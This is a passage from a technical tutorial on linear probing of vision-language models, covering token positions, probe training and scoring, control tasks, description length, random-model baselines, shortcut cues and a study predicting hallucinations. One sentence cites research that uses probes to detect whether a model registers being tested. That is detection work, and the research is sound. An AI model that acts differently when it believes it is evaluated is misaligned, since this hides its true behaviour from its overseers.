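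A toy example shows how much this can affect a probe. In it, the last token draws on only two image positions. One holds (1, 0) for the dog, and the other holds (0, 1) for a red sofa or (0, −1) for a green one. If the animal question gives these positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the last token receives (0.9, 0.1) for the red sofa and (0.9, −0.1) for the green one. If the sofa question reverses the weights, it receives (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, −0.9). With random variation added to the second number, at a standard deviation of 0.5, the best probe for the sofa's colour would be right about 58% of the time under the animal question and 96% under the sofa question, although the image positions hold the colour equally well in both cases.

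Kaduri and colleagues found a real case of this effect. They kept the hidden states of the prompt "describe the image", discarded the image tokens, and had the model answer new yes/no questions from what remained. It answered 46.7% of the colour questions correctly, no better than guessing, compared with 86.7% when it had the image. Adding back the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention raised the figure to 80%. The text positions held the information needed for a description, but that did not include enough about colour to answer the questions.

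Researchers can therefore use the question as an experimental variable. Yu and Lee train a probe on last tokens from one question, then test it, unchanged, on last tokens from reworded or negated versions. If the question is not under study, it and everything before it should stay the same throughout. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) shows that the tokens of earlier questions about the same image carry visual context forward and change which part of the image a later question attends to.

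### Four token types on document tasks

Haruka Kawasaki, Ryota Tanaka and Kyosuke Nishida compared positions directly in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*. They used Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Gemma 3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B, with the image always before the question. Of the four classifiers at each layer, one read the last token's vector and the other three read a mean:

h̄ = (1/n) · (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

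where n counts the image tokens, the text tokens or all tokens. There were four yes/no tasks, balanced so that guessing gives 50%. To avoid easy cases, they kept only examples that the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL 3B got wrong, which removed 78% of the original pool. The last column gives the accuracy of the best last-token probe at any layer of Qwen2.5-VL 32B.

| Task | Example question | Training / test examples | Best last-token probe |
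|---|---|---|---|
| Visual attributes | Is the background black? | 100,000 / 10,000 | 92.8% |
| Word recognition | Is the text in the image "Spencerlan"? (it reads "Spencerian") | 100,000 / 10,000 | 79.8% |
| Page structure | Is the red boxed region a title? | 100,000 / 10,000 | 92.9% |
| Charts | Is Pale Green the minimum? | 74,913 / 6,111 | 70.5% |

In many combinations of task and model, the last token gave the highest accuracy of the four, and its best probe always beat the model's own answers. Its accuracy usually started low and rose sharply in later layers. The mean of the text tokens was often ahead in the early layers but tended to fall near the final ones. The mean of all tokens did well on some tasks and models and badly on others. The mean of the image tokens stayed close to 50% almost everywhere.

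Kawasaki and colleagues suggest two reasons why probes on the image tokens did poorly. The image comes before the question, and averaging may dilute details that occupy only a few patches. They conclude that the last token is the most suitable position for linear probing. That is reasonable for labels like theirs, but the poor result is weak evidence of how much information the image tokens hold, because placing the image before the question is enough by itself to produce chance accuracy.

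To see why, suppose half the images have a black background and half a red one, and the questions ask about each colour equally often. A black image has the label "yes" when the question is about black and "no" when it is about red. Its image tokens are the same in both cases, so no probe on them can do better than 50%, even if they hold the colour perfectly. (In real data, some images may go with "yes" more often than others, which would give a probe a little to work with.)

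Averaging the question's tokens in does not solve the problem by itself. If the image and question tokens have not yet exchanged information, a linear probe's score is an image part plus a question part. Write these as a for the image and b for the question, with t as the threshold for "yes". The two matching pairs require

a(black) + b(black) > t and a(red) + b(red) > t

and the two mismatched pairs require

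a(black) + b(red) < t and a(red) + b(black) < t.

Adding the first two makes the sum of all four parts greater than 2t, while adding the last two makes it less than 2t, so no set of weights can satisfy both. The probe can succeed only at positions where the model has already compared the question with the image, and these are all in the text.

Three changes to the experiment would separate the two explanations:

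- **Put the question first and keep the average.** The image tokens can then attend to the question. If accuracy rises, the order was at least part of the problem. The model's own answers need checking too, since a model trained mostly on images followed by questions may do worse with the order reversed.
- **Keep the order and replace the average with the relevant patches,** such as those inside the red box. If dilution were the whole problem, accuracy should rise. If the order is enough to explain the result, it should stay near 50%.
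- **Ask every image the same question.** The label then depends on the image alone, so the order no longer matters, and any remaining failure points to dilution or to missing information.

Existing results suggest that averaging over patches should preserve a black background better than a misspelling. The background covers many patches, but the misspelling may cover only a few. If one letter covers 3 of 576 patches, those patches make up only about 0.5% of the average.

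### What the image positions hold

Other methods show that image tokens hold a lot of information. Neo and colleagues replaced selected image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B with an average token. When they replaced the tokens over the object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 on average, 87% of the model's correct answers to questions like the one about the bed became wrong. Replacing 40 random tokens made none of them wrong. Most of the information about an object is therefore in the tokens at or near its place in the image.

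They also applied the unembedding matrix to the image tokens. In the best layer for each photograph (about layer 26 on average), 23.7% of the tokens over a large object decoded to the object's name. Some decoded to finer details, such as "diam" for the diamond pattern on a sweater. In Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%, but this method detects only information that lies along the direction of a word, so a low figure does not mean that the information is missing.

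Kitano and colleagues avoided this limitation with independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions in a set of vectors without using labels. They passed 740 photographs through three VLMs without any text, then looked at the 100 image tokens that scored highest on each direction. They called a direction object-selective if most of these tokens covered the same kind of object, such as broccoli or zebras. Other directions corresponded to a location in the image, and a few examples seemed to follow colour.

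Object-selective directions were common in the early layers of all three models and became rarer towards the middle. They became more common again in the later layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B but stayed rare in Qwen3-VL-8B, where directions for location became much more common. Kitano and colleagues point out that the model may still hold the information when these directions become rarer, but spread over several directions. This would matter less for a linear probe, which can combine directions. The results suggest that the best layer for an image-token probe may differ from the best layer for the last token.

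### Alternatives to the last token

The choice of position should follow from the question. The table assumes that the image comes first.

| What the probe reads | What it can draw on | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Image and whole prompt | What is available as the model begins its answer? |
| Mean of image tokens | Image | Does the model register a property of the whole scene, such as night or day? |
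| Mean over a region | Image, mostly one object | Does the model register this object's colour or type? |
| Last image token | Image | Has the model gathered a summary of the image before the question? |
| Several vectors joined end to end | Whatever each position holds | Do these positions hold different information? |
| Attention-weighted mean | Any position | Is the information anywhere in the prompt? |

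The table omits the mean of all tokens because it is hard to interpret. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) found that a linear probe could tell image tokens from text tokens perfectly before the first layer, so the mean depends on how many of each the prompt contains. With 64 text tokens, image tokens make up 90% of the prompt if there are 576 of them and 98% if there are 2,880. In a model whose token count varies with resolution, a probe on the mean could therefore detect image size. If larger photographs happened to show dogs more often, the probe could seem to detect dogs when it was detecting size.

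Region pooling avoids most of the dilution, but it needs a box or outline for each object and a reliable way to match patches to tokens. Cropping and resizing can change which patches match which tokens. The pooled vectors may also include information from outside the box, since the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches.

Researchers have a reason to probe the last image token: under a causal mask, it can attend to every other image token. But the model may not use it as a summary. LLaVA-1.5's performance did not change when Neo and colleagues stopped the last row of image tokens from attending to the rest of the image. In Gemma 3, image tokens can all attend to one another, so the last one has no special access.

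Concatenating the activations of the last image token and the last prompt token in LLaVA-1.5-7B gives the probe 8,192 numbers. If this probe does better than a probe on either vector alone, the two vectors probably hold complementary information. Concatenating all 576 image tokens preserves every location but produces about 2.4 million numbers per image. A probe with that many weights can easily memorise a dataset of 10,000 images, and it would not work on a model whose number of image tokens varies.

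Attention-weighted pooling learns how much weight to give each token. In *ReLope*, the probe has an extra learned vector q, the same length as a hidden state. It scores each token by comparing its hidden state with q, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the hidden states. If q starts near zero, the weights start nearly equal, so training begins close to mean pooling and can then shift weight to useful positions in the image or text. *Monkey Jump* notes that using only the last token is a special case of attention-weighted pooling, and the two performed about equally well in its experiments. Because the weights depend on the hidden states, the probe as a whole is no longer linear. Its success shows that the information is somewhere in the prompt, and a separate linear probe at the positions with the largest weights can test whether the information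 is linearly decodable there.

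## Fitting a linear probe and scoring it

Suppose a researcher asks LLaVA-1.5-7B the same question about 1,000 photographs, 500 with a dog and 500 without, and saves the last-token vector for each. The researcher trains a probe on 800 of the vectors, uses 100 to choose its settings, and keeps 100 for the final test. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) used sets of this size to test whether small VLMs represent things that matter to a driver, such as a pedestrian ahead. Its images were rendered in a driving simulator, and its probes on the language model took the last token's vector concatenated with the mean of the image tokens' vectors.

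### The formulas

For each class, a linear probe computes a score, or logit, from the hidden state h:

z = W · h + b

W has one row of weights per class, and b has one constant per class. A probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers learns 5 × 4,096 weights and 5 constants to tell apart images with zero to four pedestrians. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters, so one row and one constant are enough, or 4,097 numbers in all.

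A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training then looks for the W and b that minimise

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ · ‖W‖²

where N is the number of training images, yᵢ is the label of image i, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term is the cross-entropy loss. If "dog" leads by 2 points, the probe gives it a probability of 0.88, which costs 0.13 if the photograph shows a dog and 2.13 if it doesn't. The second term, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. Some software asks for the inverse of this strength, C. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports C = 0.5, which in the convention of the scikit-learn library would mean λ = 1/800 for 800 images.

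For a quantity, such as a distance in metres, the usual choice is ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ · ‖w‖²

The probe's score is R², the share of the variation in y that its predictions explain. Always predicting the mean gives 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used ridge regression to predict the probability a language model gave each token, with one version restricted to the last token of each sentence.

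The simplest probe needs no training. The researcher averages the vectors of the dog photographs, averages the others, and uses the difference as the weights:

w = μ(dog) − μ(no dog)

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used four such directions at the prompt's final token, alongside six trained probes, to detect whether a language model registers that someone is testing it. According to *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), the weights of a trained probe approximate the same difference of means, but this holds only if the vectors vary about equally in all directions within each class. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.5 in the first coordinate and 5 in the second. The difference of means weights both coordinates equally and classifies about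 58% of examples correctly. The best linear probe relies almost entirely on the first coordinate and classifies 84% correctly.

Standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, largely solves this problem. In the example, it raises the difference of means to 84% too, though it would help less if the variation in the two coordinates were correlated. Theodoridis and colleagues standardised because the coordinates' spread differed a lot between layers. Rescaling cannot change whether a linear probe can separate the classes, since the weights and constants can compensate for it. But it does change the solution that a penalised probe reaches, because a coordinate with a small range needs a large weight to have much effect, and the penalty discourages large weights. The means and standard deviations should come from the training images alone, or information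 about the test images leaks into the probe.

### Why training accuracy says nothing

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit any labelling of the 800 training photographs, including one made by tossing a coin for each.

To see why, write +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and look for weights that satisfy w · hᵢ = yᵢ for every photograph. That is 800 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the 800 vectors are linearly independent, which those of different photographs almost always are, a solution exists. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix H, one solution is

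w = Hᵀ (H Hᵀ)⁻¹ y

Every score then has the right sign, so training accuracy is 100% regardless of what the photographs show. On new photographs with new coin tosses, the same probe would be right half the time.

The number of points a linear probe can fit under every possible labelling depends on the number of coordinates. In a plane, a straight line can divide three points in every possible way, unless they all lie on one line. It cannot do this with four points. For example, no line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. With d coordinates, the limit is d + 1 points in general position, meaning without coincidental alignments. LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so the limit is 4,097 photographs. At twice that number, a linear probe can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings. The document tasks of Kawasaki and colleagues had up to 100,000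 training examples, far too many for a probe to fit arbitrary labels perfectly, but most probing datasets are much smaller.

When a probe can separate the training images perfectly, doubling all its weights makes it more confident and lowers the loss further, so the weights would grow indefinitely without an L2 penalty. The penalty keeps the weights small, and a solution with small weights tends to rely on directions in which the classes differ clearly.

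### Keeping the test images separate

Because the probe can memorise so easily, it has to be tested on photographs it wasn't trained on. A random split of the files isn't always enough to ensure this. If the dataset contains five crops of one dog photograph, some may land in the training set and others in the test set, and the probe can classify the test crops correctly by matching the garden in the background. The same happens when several wordings of a question share one photograph. All examples that use the same photograph should therefore go into the same part of the split.

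Pairs of images with opposite labels create the reverse problem. Suppose the training set has a street with a pedestrian, and the test set has the same street without one. A probe that has memorised the street will wrongly predict "pedestrian", so accuracy can fall below chance. Theodoridis and colleagues avoided both problems by splitting their data by simulated town. For most concepts, they trained on eight towns, validated on a ninth and tested on a tenth.

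To choose a setting such as λ, the researcher trains one probe for each of several values, keeps the one that does best on the validation images, and scores only that one on the test images. Theodoridis and colleagues chose the learning rate this way, repeated the whole procedure ten times, and averaged the test accuracies. Choosing settings on the test images would inflate the result. If ten probes were no better than chance, and independent of one another, the best would still get about 58 of 100 test images right on average. Choosing the best of many layers by test accuracy inflates the result in the same way.

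### What 90 out of 100 means

Suppose the dog probe classifies 90 of the 100 test photographs correctly. Another 100 photographs would probably give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the accuracy on all photographs of this kind. For a proportion p out of n, with k = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + k²/2n ± k · √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)) / (1 + k²/n)

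With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the Wilson interval is (0.919 ± 0.062) / 1.038, or about 83% to 94%. With 900 correct out of 1,000, it narrows to 88% to 92%. The more familiar formula, p ± k · √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. For 100 correct out of 100, its interval has zero width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

Small differences in accuracy between probes mean little on a test set of 100 photographs. If one probe gets 90 right and another gets 86, the comparison depends only on the photographs that exactly one of them gets right. Even if the first probe is right on every photograph the second gets right, there are only four of these, all in the first probe's favor. Two equally good probes that differed on four photographs would produce a four-to-zero split, in either direction, one time in eight.

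Repeating the training does not remove this uncertainty. Accuracy across Theodoridis and colleagues' ten runs had an average standard deviation of only 0.02, but every run used the same test images, so this figure measures only the randomness of training. The Wilson interval treats the test images as independent draws. If all 100 come from one town, the interval applies to other images of that town, and accuracy in a different town could fall outside it.

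### Class balance and chance

If 900 of the 1,000 photographs showed dogs, a probe could score the same 90% by always answering "dog." The easiest solution is to use equal numbers of each class. Where that is impossible, researchers can report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. Always answering "dog" would then score 50%. They can also shuffle the labels and retrain the probe many times, then count how often a shuffled run scores at least as well as the real one. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe for a language model's type of response reached a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87 and, from layer 16 onward, beat all 200 shuffled runs, which gives a p-value of (0 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.005.

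Accuracy also means different things with different numbers of classes. Theodoridis and colleagues had two classes for most concepts but five for counting, so they used a chance-corrected score:

a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. It is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe.

| Accuracy | Two classes (c = 0.5) | Five classes (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
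| 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 84% | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.875 |

The correction also applies to the interval, so 83% to 94% becomes about 0.65 to 0.89. Theodoridis and colleagues set negative values to zero, which makes their charts easier to read but hides below-chance accuracy. Below-chance accuracy can indicate that paired images ended up on both sides of the split.

Chance is often too low a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) replaces c with a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs, and 1 with a ceiling, the best score achievable from the full input. In one of its tests, probes on scGPT, a model of gene activity in cells, reached an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the probes covered similar shares of the range from floor to ceiling, 57% and 52%. For a VLM, the floor might be the score of a classifier given only the text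 or only the image.

### Linear and non-linear probes

A more flexible probe often scores higher. The usual alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that computes intermediate features before the final scores. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), linear probes on the image encoder DINO ResNet-50 reached 80% and two-layer MLPs 92% when the training data covered 93% of the possible combinations of attributes. The MLP's advantage usually shrank with fewer combinations. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 25% of the combinations, the MLP scored 55% and the linear probe 59%.

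A stronger probe can compute a feature itself. For example, a deep network trained on raw pixels can detect dogs, but that doesn't mean the pixels represent dogs in any useful sense. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the coordinates, so if it succeeds, most of the computation must have happened earlier. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows how far a non-linear probe can mislead. It took vectors from models of molecules and removed everything that a linear function of the chemical composition could predict. Ridge regression, a linear method, could then no longer recover average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, but gradient-boosted trees, a non-linear method, still recovered it with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95 by combining the non-linear information that remained.

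A second reason for using linear probes is the model's own linear structure. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that any feature the model reads through a linear map, such as its output layer, must lie in a fixed set of directions, whatever the context. To test this, they trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but gave it an MLP instead of a linear output layer. The model got about 95% of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. A model with a non-linear output can evidently encode its answer in a way that a linear probe misses. Ordinary VLMs have a linear output, so a probe is less likely to miss information near the end of the network than in the middle, where feed-forward layers can still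 transform it.

Non-linear probes are still useful as a check, or when there is a specific reason to expect the property to be encoded non-linearly. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that non-linear probes raised accuracy without changing the conclusions. With them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still beat LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy still rose up to layer 20 and then declined. But *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that if the probe can approximate any function, a positive result may reflect the probe's power rather than the representation. Success with an MLP therefore supports only the weaker claim that a small network can learn to compute the property from the vector.

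### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word in a sentence had. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb everywhere it appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

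| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Weight decay, which works like the L2 penalty, and smaller training sets could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to regularize probes, did not help reliably. But the linear probe was not always the better choice. MLPs were clearly more accurate than the simplest probe (92.3% against 89.0%) at finding the word on which each word depends grammatically.

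Control tasks need adjustment for images. The word "dog" appears in both training and test sentences, but a photograph appears only once. If every photograph gets its own random label, any probe's test accuracy on the control task will be about 50%, so selectivity will be accuracy on the real task minus about 50 percentage points. The random labels have to be assigned to something that appears in both sets, such as a dog breed. With photographs of 40 breeds, the researcher could randomly label each breed "yes" or "no" and test the probe on new photographs of the same breeds.

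*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to hidden states from written-out reasoning. Its probes predict which states will help a model reach the right answer when a researcher patches them into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position one random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one.)

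### Good representation or good learner?

Does a high score show that the vector represents the property well, or that the probe learned the task well? Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. In their view, probing should estimate how much information the vector h contains about the label y, and the probe's average loss on new data has three parts:

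loss = H(y) − I(y; h) + E

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the vector, I(y; h) is the information the vector provides about the label, and E is the probe's own error, which is never negative. With equal numbers of dog and no-dog photographs, H(y) is 1 bit. If the loss is 0.4 bits, the vector must contain at least 0.6 bits of information about whether the photograph shows a dog. A better probe has a smaller E and gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best probe available, however complex. They also object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, although memorising is a legitimate part of learning a language.

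The argument is sound for measuring information, but it also shows why information is the wrong quantity for most probing studies. Two different photographs almost never produce exactly the same last-token vector once attention has brought in the image. The vector therefore identifies the photograph in principle, and a perfect probe could recover anything the photograph shows from almost any layer of almost any VLM. Pimentel and colleagues reach the same conclusion for text and suggest that researchers instead define how easy the information is to extract. Their own measurements depended on ease of extraction. In theory, the vectors of the language model BERT hold at least as much information about parts of speech as vectors that ignore context, but the estimates were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages because the probes had limited training data. A linear probe is one simple, if crude,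 way to specify what counts as easy.

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could be responsible for success on a control task's random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this because a method that replaces the classifier with a prompt scored 74% on a control task, even though other tests suggested that the method learned little by itself. If a vector identifies the word clearly, memorising a label for each word becomes easier, so control accuracy reflects the representation as well as the probe. In the breed example, a model that separates breeds well would lower the selectivity of a probe for dogs, even if the probe's design stayed the same.

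High selectivity only makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy. If most of the dogs in the photographs were on grass, a probe that detected grass instead of dogs could also be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore over-interprets high selectivity when it treats it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

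Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a different kind of evidence that the structure lies in the vectors. They approximated each sentence's vector with a formula that combines words with their grammatical roles, then derived the probe's weights from that formula instead of training them. These probes did about as well as trained ones. The sentences all followed one simple template, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

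### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels, as well as how well it predicts them. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the 800 training vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each yes/no label takes 1 bit, so the message takes 800 bits. A probe can shorten the message because a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

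In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks, the first 100 without compression. She and the receiver then train the same probe on those 100, and she uses its predictions to encode the next 100. They retrain on all 200 before the next block, and so on. The table compares two invented properties that a probe eventually predicts equally well.

| Block | Labels already sent | Easy property | Hard property |
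|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Next 100 | 100 | 50 bits | 90 bits |
| Next 200 | 200 | 70 bits | 140 bits |
| Last 400 | 400 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Total | | 320 bits | 430 bits |

The final block takes the same number of bits for both properties, but the probe needed more examples to reach that level on the hard one. Coin-toss labels would take 800 bits or more, because earlier tosses do not help to predict later ones. Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, counts the complexity of the probe's weights directly in the code length, and it gave similar results.

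"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger MLP. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). Description length correctly favoured the real tags, which took 173,000 bits with the online code, compared with 302,000 for the random tags. Accuracy favoured the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while description length favoured the real tags in all ten. Description length also ranked ELMo's layers more consistently when the random seed changed.

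Description length therefore removes much of the need to find a suitably weak probe. Its value still depends on the number of images, the type of probe and, for the online code, the block size, so only values from the same set-up are comparable. It is also no better than accuracy at exposing a false cue, because a cue such as grass could shorten the code for the labels as well as raise accuracy.

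### Comparison with an untrained model

A probe may also succeed because of what the input and the architecture provide, even if the model's training contributes nothing. To test this, researchers run the same procedure on a model with random weights. The difference in accuracy can be surprisingly small. In Voita and Titov's tests, part-of-speech probes reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when the layers above the word vectors had random weights. The description lengths differed more, at 192,000 and 294,000 bits respectively.

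*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The researcher creates B random versions of the model, probes each one, and computes

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on the random versions. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and survives random processing.

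The meaning of the baseline depends on which parts of the VLM are randomised. If only the language model's layers are random, the vision encoder still supplies trained features, and random attention still mixes them into the last position. A high baseline then suggests that the probe's score comes mostly from the encoder's features. Randomising the encoder as well shows how much the architecture alone can extract from the pixels. At 0.09 seconds per image, running 1,000 photographs through 100 random versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B would take about two and a half hours.

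### What a failed probe allows one to say

Suppose the probe gets 55 of the 100 test photographs right. The Wilson interval runs from 45% to 64%, so the result is compatible with either guessing or a weak signal. More test photographs would narrow the interval. If accuracy stays near 50%, then by the decomposition of the loss, either the vector contains little information about the dog or the probe failed to extract it.

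Changing only the labels can greatly change a linear probe's accuracy. Garg re-examined probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty reached 74%, below the 80% achievable by knowing only who had placed each disc. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms of whose disc was on each square rather than its color.

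Training an MLP on the same vectors can help test for a non-linear code, provided an MLP is also trained on the baseline. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) did this for spatial relations in captions, using CLIP's text encoder. At the last layer, the linear probe scored 0.066 and the MLP only 0.086, while a linear probe on a plain list of the caption's words scored 0.359. This suggests that the encoder had lost the relation rather than encoded it non-linearly. In the early layers, the MLP scored up to 0.214, but an MLP trained on the word list scored about the same.

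A model may use a direction even when several decoders fail. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined ten cases in which adding a vector to a language model's hidden states made it perform a task, but applying the unembedding matrix to those states did not reveal the answer. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of these cases. In the other five, every decoder failed, but steering still worked 46% to 90% of the time.

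A probe's failure is most informative when the probe is applied after the final normalisation. Theodoridis and colleagues argue that information that a linear probe cannot decode there cannot influence the output, because only a linear map remains. This is nearly right for the first word of the answer if only two tokens are compared. If "Yes" and "yes" both count, the combined rule need not be linear. The model's own choice between "Yes" and "No" is also a linear probe on this vector, so its accuracy provides a check on the trained probe. If the model answers 90% of the dog questions correctly in this way and the trained probe gets only 55%, the weights for a good probe exist, and the fault lies in the training procedure or the saved vectors.

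## Cues a probe can use in place of the concept

A probe meant to detect dogs may detect grass instead and still beat a control task. Such a probe relies on a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the label in the data but is not the concept under study. Last-token probes are especially vulnerable to shortcuts because information about a cue anywhere in the image or text can reach the last token.

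Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect dogs. If the dog photographs come from a pet website and the others from street cameras, the probe can learn the difference in image style. If every prompt asks "Is there a dog?", the model is about to answer "yes" for one group and "no" for the other, and a probe on a late layer can learn to predict the answer word instead of detecting the dog. If the questions vary, their wording may correlate with the label. If they come from several benchmarks, the probe may learn to distinguish the benchmarks, which can differ in typical answer or difficulty. Even the length of the prompt, or the position of a word in a text, can be enough to predict the label.

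### A dataset in which the question is enough

The table describes an invented dataset of 400 photographs with one question each. The label shows whether the object in the question appears in the photograph.

| Question | "Yes" is correct | "No" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a person in the image? | 150 | 50 |
| Is there a giraffe in the image? | 50 | 150 |

Always giving the same answer scores 50%, but a classifier that never receives an image can score 75% (300 out of 400) by answering "yes" to every question about a person and "no" to every question about a giraffe. A linear probe on the last token can apply the same rule.

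Now suppose the probe scores 80%. That is 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, but only 20% of the way there from the question-only classifier. When the exceptions are scored separately, the probe might be right on 285 of the 300 photographs that fit the rule (95%) but only 35 of the 100 that break it (35%). On a test set with equal numbers in all four cells, its accuracy would fall to 65%.

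With the same dataset, a probe could predict a model's errors even if the model doesn't represent them. If a VLM answers "yes" to all 400 questions, it is wrong about 50 of the people and 150 of the giraffes. The word "giraffe" then predicts an error with 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75. Recent VLMs do sometimes give the same answer regardless of the input. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when three models were tested without images, many of the scores that persisted came from constant answers that happened to match frequent labels.

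### HALP: predicting hallucinations from one forward pass

The largest study of this kind, *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026), also aimed to predict errors. It tested whether one forward pass is enough to predict that a VLM will hallucinate, meaning that its answer will not fit the image. The study used 10,000 questions with images from six benchmarks: 3,926 from AMBER, 2,784 from HaloQuest, 1,230 from POPE, and the rest from MME, HallusionBench and MathVista. The benchmarks have little in common. POPE's questions are about whether an object is in a photograph, HaloQuest's are adversarial, and MathVista's test mathematical reasoning. About two thirds of the questions had a yes/no answer.

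Eight VLMs with 2.2 to 12 billion parameters answered the questions, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer without seeing the image. It labelled an answer a hallucination only if the answer invented objects, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong. On a sample of 200, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human annotators 97% of the time. Under these rules, a miscalculation on a MathVista problem counts as a hallucination, so the label means something close to "wrong answer".

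Kogilathota and colleagues trained each probe on one of three vectors: the mean of the vision encoder's output, the hidden state at the last image token, or the hidden state at the last query token, which is the final position in the combined image and question input. The probes were three-layer MLPs with 512, 256 and 128 hidden units, so their success does not show that the information is linearly decodable. The researchers used 80% of the questions for training and the other 20% for validation, with the same mix of hallucination types in both parts. They do not mention grouping questions by image, so questions about the same photograph could appear in both parts.

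The table gives the AUROC for each model. The two middle columns use the final layer, and the last column uses the earliest layer that Kogilathota and colleagues recorded.

| Model | Vision encoder | Last image token | Last query token | Last query token, earliest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| FastVLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
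| Molmo 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Phi-4 VL 5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

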